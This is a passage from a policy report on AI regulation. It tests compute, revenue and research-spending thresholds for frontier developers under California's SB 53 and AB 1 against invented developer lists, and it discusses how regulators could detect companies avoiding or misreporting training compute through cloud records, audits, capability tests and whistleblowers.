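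Taken literally, this phrase sets no size threshold, so a two-person company that builds a chatbot for dentists would need independent testing. That is probably not the intention, because the summary is mostly about escaped models, emergency shutdowns and AI that designs its own successors, which are problems for the most advanced developers. Before the phrase could go into a statute, somebody would have to decide which standards are cheap enough to apply to every company and which should apply only above a threshold.

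The legislature began to do that within three weeks. On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would amend SB 53. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, writes in *RTFB* that it would lower the compute threshold to 10^25. He also writes that AB 1 and SB 27 carry out the November report and in some places go further, so the lower threshold may be the legislators' own addition.

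AB 1 also changes the test for large developers. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a page on the bill from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, defines them as companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. They would have to host state-assigned evaluators, while all frontier developers would have to report critical incidents within 24 hours. Here is where four invented developers would fall under the three sets of thresholds, assuming that all their research spending is on frontier AI.

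| Developer | Compute | AI revenue | Research spending | SB 53 today | Anthropic's June proposal | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $30 million | $80 million | Exempt | Exempt | Lighter duties |
| Mid-sized developer | 2 × 10^25 | $200 million | $400 million | Exempt | Exempt | All duties |
| Large software company | 3 × 10^25 | $8 billion | $2 billion | Exempt | All duties | All duties |
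| Well-funded newcomer | 3 × 10^26 | $50 million | $1.5 billion | Lighter duties | All duties | All duties |

Sacks's objection fits AB 1 better than the proposal he was criticising, because the Californian bill would cover both the start-up and the mid-sized developer. The burden on the start-up depends on how much work the lighter duties involve. The mid-sized developer is the harder case because it would have to host state-assigned evaluators, although its research budget is well under half of Anthropic's $1 billion threshold.

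Spending is a better test than revenue for a new developer with plenty of money but hardly any sales. A drafter who likes that feature of AB 1 but worries about burdening mid-sized developers could keep the spending test and raise the threshold, or set a higher threshold for the evaluator requirement than for the other duties.

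## Testing a draft threshold and checking it in force

A drafter can test a threshold on a list of developers before it becomes law. The eight developers below and their figures are invented. The last column gives the share of tasks that each developer's best model completes in a test of dangerous abilities. For simplicity, the test is always accurate, and the law ought to cover any developer whose model scores 50 percent or more.

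| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Revenue | Research spending | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, the market leader | 4 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $12 billion | 80% |
| Birch, a thrifty rival | 6 × 10^25 | $9 billion | $6 billion | 75% |
| Cedar, a well-funded newcomer | 1.3 × 10^26 | $40 million | $1.5 billion | 65% |
| Dogwood, a conglomerate with a clumsy model | 3 × 10^26 | $30 billion | $3 billion | 30% |
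| Elm, a software company | 2 × 10^25 | $4 billion | $400 million | 20% |
| Fir, a mid-sized developer | 1.2 × 10^25 | $600 million | $300 million | 25% |
| Gorse, which trains on larger models' outputs | 8 × 10^24 | $150 million | $200 million | 60% |
| Hazel, a start-up | 1.5 × 10^25 | $30 million | $80 million | 15% |

The next table applies four draft rules to this list. Where a rule includes a power to designate, the regulator has only enough staff to build one case at a time. The regulator starts with Cedar, because its research spending of $1.5 billion a year makes it hard to overlook.

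| Draft rule | Covered | Covered needlessly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 alone | Alder, Cedar, Dogwood | Dogwood | Birch, Gorse |
| 10^26 and $500 million revenue | Alder, Dogwood | Dogwood | Birch, Cedar, Gorse |
| 10^25 and $500 million revenue | Alder, Birch, Dogwood, Elm, Fir | Dogwood, Elm, Fir | Cedar, Gorse |
| 10^25 and $500 million revenue, plus designation | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood, Elm, Fir | Dogwood, Elm, Fir | Gorse |

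A threshold of 10^26 alone makes fewer errors than 10^25 with a revenue test. Each misses two dangerous developers, but the lower threshold burdens three harmless ones instead of one. Adding designation to the lower threshold reduces its misses to one. The combination is then better than 10^26 alone if missing a dangerous developer is worse than covering two more harmless ones and having to build the case against Cedar.

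The revenue test correctly exempts Hazel, but it also exempts Cedar, which could easily afford the duties. An alternative test of $1 billion in research spending, like the one in Anthropic's June proposal, would cover Cedar and still exempt Hazel. The regulator could then use its one case on Gorse, and the rule would cover every company on the list that it should.

### After two developers respond

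Now suppose the duties are heavy enough to be worth avoiding. If the only threshold is 10^26 operations, Cedar cuts its next run to 9 × 10^25 and lets the model work longer on each answer, which keeps its score at 62 percent. Under either rule with a threshold at 10^25, Fir cuts its run to 9 × 10^24 and its score falls to 24 percent.

Once Cedar avoids the threshold, 10^26 alone does no better than 10^26 with a revenue test. No company avoids the version with the revenue test, but only because the two it covers are far above the line. When Fir avoids the threshold, the error count falls because the rule no longer covers a harmless developer. But Fir is then selling a worse model than its customers wanted, and a table like this leaves out that loss. Cedar gains nothing by shrinking its run if the regulator has designated it, because designation does not depend on compute.

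### Two years later

The third run uses the original figures, moved forward two years. Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood now train with ten times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which would mean a 25-fold increase over two years, but publicly known growth has lately been slower. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, hardly more than Grok 3 in early 2025.

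The other four developers have flat budgets. Chips deliver about 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, so after two years the same money buys 2.2 times the compute. Under the central estimate, better algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, which cuts it by a factor of eight over the same two years.

A ninth developer, Ivy, has appeared in the meantime, with a run that cost about $1.3 million in rented chips. A newcomer like this is plausible because it can build on someone else's work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only six to seven months in hacking ability.

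| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Revenue | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4 × 10^27 | $45 billion | 95% |
| Birch | 6 × 10^26 | $25 billion | 92% |
| Cedar | 1.3 × 10^27 | $700 million | 90% |
| Dogwood | 3 × 10^27 | $35 billion | 60% |
| Elm | 4.4 × 10^25 | $5 billion | 55% |
| Fir | 2.6 × 10^25 | $700 million | 45% |
| Gorse | 1.8 × 10^25 | $300 million | 85% |
| Hazel | 3.3 × 10^25 | $60 million | 40% |
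| Ivy | 2 × 10^24 | None | 55% |

Cedar now meets the revenue test, so the regulator can drop that designation and take up Gorse. These are the errors in the second and third runs:

| Draft rule | Needless, after responses | Missed, after responses | Needless, two years on | Missed, two years on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 alone | Dogwood | Birch, Cedar, Gorse | None | Elm, Gorse, Ivy |
| 10^26 and revenue | Dogwood | Birch, Cedar, Gorse | None | Elm, Gorse, Ivy |
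| 10^25 and revenue | Dogwood, Elm | Cedar, Gorse | Fir | Gorse, Ivy |
| 10^25 and revenue, plus designation | Dogwood, Elm | Gorse | Fir | Ivy |

The lower line now looks clearly better, but only if a score of 50 percent is still dangerous. If defences have improved by then and the mark should be 70 percent, Dogwood, Elm and Ivy count as harmless. The rules at 10^26 then burden one harmless developer and miss Gorse, while the rule at 10^25 with revenue burdens three and also misses Gorse. Lowering the compute line would have burdened more harmless developers without catching any more dangerous ones.

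### Replacing the invented figures with real ones

For real models, the compute column has to hold ranges instead of single figures. The best public source is Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025 and counts 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Eight of the 33 have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, and Epoch AI rates only nine of the other 25 estimates as high-precision. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25 FLOP, but the researchers could not rule out that they reach it.

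| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware, training time and company statements | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Guess from smaller models, probably 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Unclear |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Yes | Unclear |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Number of parameters and amount of data | Yes | No |
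| Inflection-2 (Inflection) | 1.0 × 10^25 | Company's own figure | On the line | No |
| o3 (OpenAI) | None | Built on a large model | Probably | Unknown |

The figure for GPT-4.5 comes from a curve that relates benchmark scores to compute. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put GPT-4.5 at 1.4 × 10^26, and the later Epoch AI data that CSIS used in May 2026 puts it above 10^26. So the case for treating OpenAI as a frontier developer because of this one model is less secure than the later figure alone suggests.

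Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's database, gives 90 percent ranges for the database's estimates. The range is a factor of three either way for estimates labelled confident, ten for likely and 31 for speculative. A confident estimate of 5 × 10^25 therefore has a range of 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26. An outsider who wants to be fairly sure that a model is above 10^26 needs a confident estimate of at least 3 × 10^26. The database also records fine-tuning in a separate column, whereas California adds it to the total, so a model listed below 10^26 could still be above the legal threshold.

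The practical approach is to run the exercise with low, central and high figures for each model. A rule that covers the right companies in all three cases is preferable to one that does slightly better on the central figures only.

### What to record once the rule is in force

The regulator should start collecting data before the rule begins. The Finnish researchers could check their prediction because they had data from before and after a repeal, and the same comparison is possible when a new law begins. New York's and Illinois's laws begin in January 2027, so each state could ask for 2026 figures in a developer's first filing.

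It also needs to hear from developers below the line, since those are the ones it might be missing. A one-page registration form, required at a tenth of the threshold, would be enough. With a threshold of 10^25, the form would cover both Gorse and Ivy. By Kumar and Manning's count, this might add 15 forms a year. The true number could be several times higher, since Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) warns that lists of notable models leave out many that are far behind the frontier.

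| What to record | Sign of failure | What has probably gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Declared compute for each registered model, with chip-hours and utilisation | Several totals just below the line, or unusually low utilisation | Developers are holding back or misreporting |
| Incidents at exempt developers and with exempt models | Serious incidents come from exempt models about as often as from covered ones | The line is too high or measures the wrong thing |
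| New entrants, their size when they cross, and any sale of the company | Fewer companies cross than before, or start-ups sell themselves shortly before they would | Too many duties start at one point |
| New companies, their owners, and transfers of chips, staff or models | A model moves to a company that its old developer doesn't formally control but still supplies | The rule on affiliates is too narrow |
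| Hours and money spent on each duty, by size of developer | The smallest covered developers spend a far larger share of their budget, or nobody uses what they file | A duty starts too low or should not exist |
| Date, reason and evidence for each change to the number | The number moves without new evidence, or stays put while coverage doubles or halves | Lobbying or neglect is setting the threshold |

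The regulator should set a number for each of these signs before the rule takes effect. Otherwise each side will decide afterwards which figures count as failure. For instance, the regulator could promise a review if three of the ten most capable models are exempt.

Several of the signs can have innocent causes. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the smaller run to commercial pressure, because scaling up the later stages of training would have taken OpenAI longer. A regulator who saw only the two compute totals might suspect avoidance. Planning documents written before the run are better evidence of motive than an explanation the developer writes afterwards.

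Incident counts are the easiest to misread. According to AGORA's text of SB 53, California encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller models. Exempt developers have no duty to report, although any member of the public may file a report. A year with no reports from below the threshold would therefore be weak evidence of safety there. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised incidents. Because the law covers only a few companies, only the office will have the useful breakdown.

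New York's switch to California's revenue test, which Morrison Foerster describes, is a fair model for the last row of the table because a reviewer can check whether the two states' tests still match. California's own revenue threshold was negotiated, and a later reviewer has nothing to test it against.

### Too few models to count

There are too few AI models for bunching estimation, which otherwise seems to suit the first row of the table. The method worked on about 200,000 French manufacturers a year. Kumar and Manning forecast about 15 new models a year near the frontier. If these are spread evenly over a tenfold band on a logarithmic scale, about 1.5 of them will fall between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 each year.

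Four or more models will fall in that range by chance about one year in 15, so a regulator should see at least five before suspecting avoidance. If avoidance doubled the expected number to three, the regulator would still see five or more in fewer than one year in five. Detecting the doubling with reasonable reliability would take about six years of data, and by then the largest training runs and the best algorithms would have changed so much that the early years would be a poor guide to the later ones.

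Even this is optimistic, because it treats each model as a separate decision. Several companies have more than one model on Epoch AI's list, and one company's policy can put three models on the same side of a threshold. The estimates, which can be off by a factor of 2.2, are also far too rough to place models within a range whose upper end is only 1.25 times its lower end. No model on the public list with a numerical estimate falls between 6.4 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26, which is consistent with any level of avoidance, from none to widespread.

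Small numbers do have one advantage. Nobody could audit 200,000 manufacturers, but a regulator can look closely at every developer near an AI threshold.

### Chip and cloud records

Suppose a developer declares 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and its cloud provider's bills show 95 million hours on H100 chips for the same run. The declared total implies a utilisation of 28 percent. Epoch AI's guide gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs, and even at 30 percent the total would be 1.03 × 10^26. Utilisation may have been as low as the declaration implies, but the regulator can ask why, and the developer should be able to answer from its logs.

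Bills for everything a developer rents are much less useful than bills for one run. Total bills can show that a small developer stayed under the American threshold of 10^26 operations, because a company that rented only 20 million H100-hours in a year cannot have reached it with them at normal utilisation. But a large total doesn't show that any single run crossed the threshold. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, which at this report's rental price would buy around 3.6 × 10^27 operations, 36 times the threshold. Yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that most of that money went to experiments rather than final training runs.

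Cloud companies could watch for this without reading customers' code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold. At 35 percent utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 79 million H100-hours, so a warning at a quarter of the threshold would come at about 20 million H100-hours. Someone would still have to combine the records of different providers. The paper also reports software that identifies AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

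Rental records would cover much of the frontier, since Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) finds that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. They would not cover a company such as Google that trains on its own chips, but its electricity meter would offer a rough check. Epoch AI's guide multiplies a chip's power draw by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses. For 50,000 H100s at 700 watts each, this gives about 69 megawatts. A reading that high would expose a developer that claimed to have used 20,000 chips, but it would not settle a dispute over utilisation.

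Watching only the leading companies would also miss newcomers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably use under half of the world's AI compute. Chips that meter their own operations would be the most direct solution, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be widely adopted.

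### Audits, outside tests and whistleblowers

An auditor of compute accounts would first check which runs the developer counted. Counting or omitting failed runs, reinforcement learning or work by sister companies can move a total across the threshold, so the regulator should publish a standard accounting form with a row for each. The auditor would then trace the totals to bills and job logs, and interview the engineers who kept the logs.

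Brundage and colleagues grade AI audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor relies on the company's word. They recommend that the developers closest to the frontier reach the second level soon. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and they do not think the top two levels are feasible yet. For now, an audit based on the developer's own files will catch careless counting better than fraud, which is why the outside records matter. California is building up a supply of auditors. Its governor says two recently signed laws set up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

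Tests of ability can expose large understatements of compute. The regulator would reverse Epoch AI's method and ask why a model scores so much better than others with the same declared total. In the invented example, Gorse reached 60 percent with less than half the compute that Elm needed to reach 20 percent, because Gorse was trained on larger models' outputs. Better research or a false compute figure could produce the same result, and the regulator could not tell from the test which explanation was right. Nor would the test detect a developer that understated its total by 10 percent. It is still worth running, because a score that shows dangerous ability matters even if the compute figure is accurate.

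An employee may be the best source of evidence of deliberate fraud. SB 53 protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, even if the danger comes from a model below 10^26 operations. But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules the chips, and would know that a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations had been recorded as 9 × 10^25, is probably not covered and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protection also applies only at frontier developers, so an employee who wrongly suspects that the company has crossed the threshold, having miscounted, might never have been covered. Legislators could close both gaps by extending the protection to anyone who handles compute records at a registered developer.
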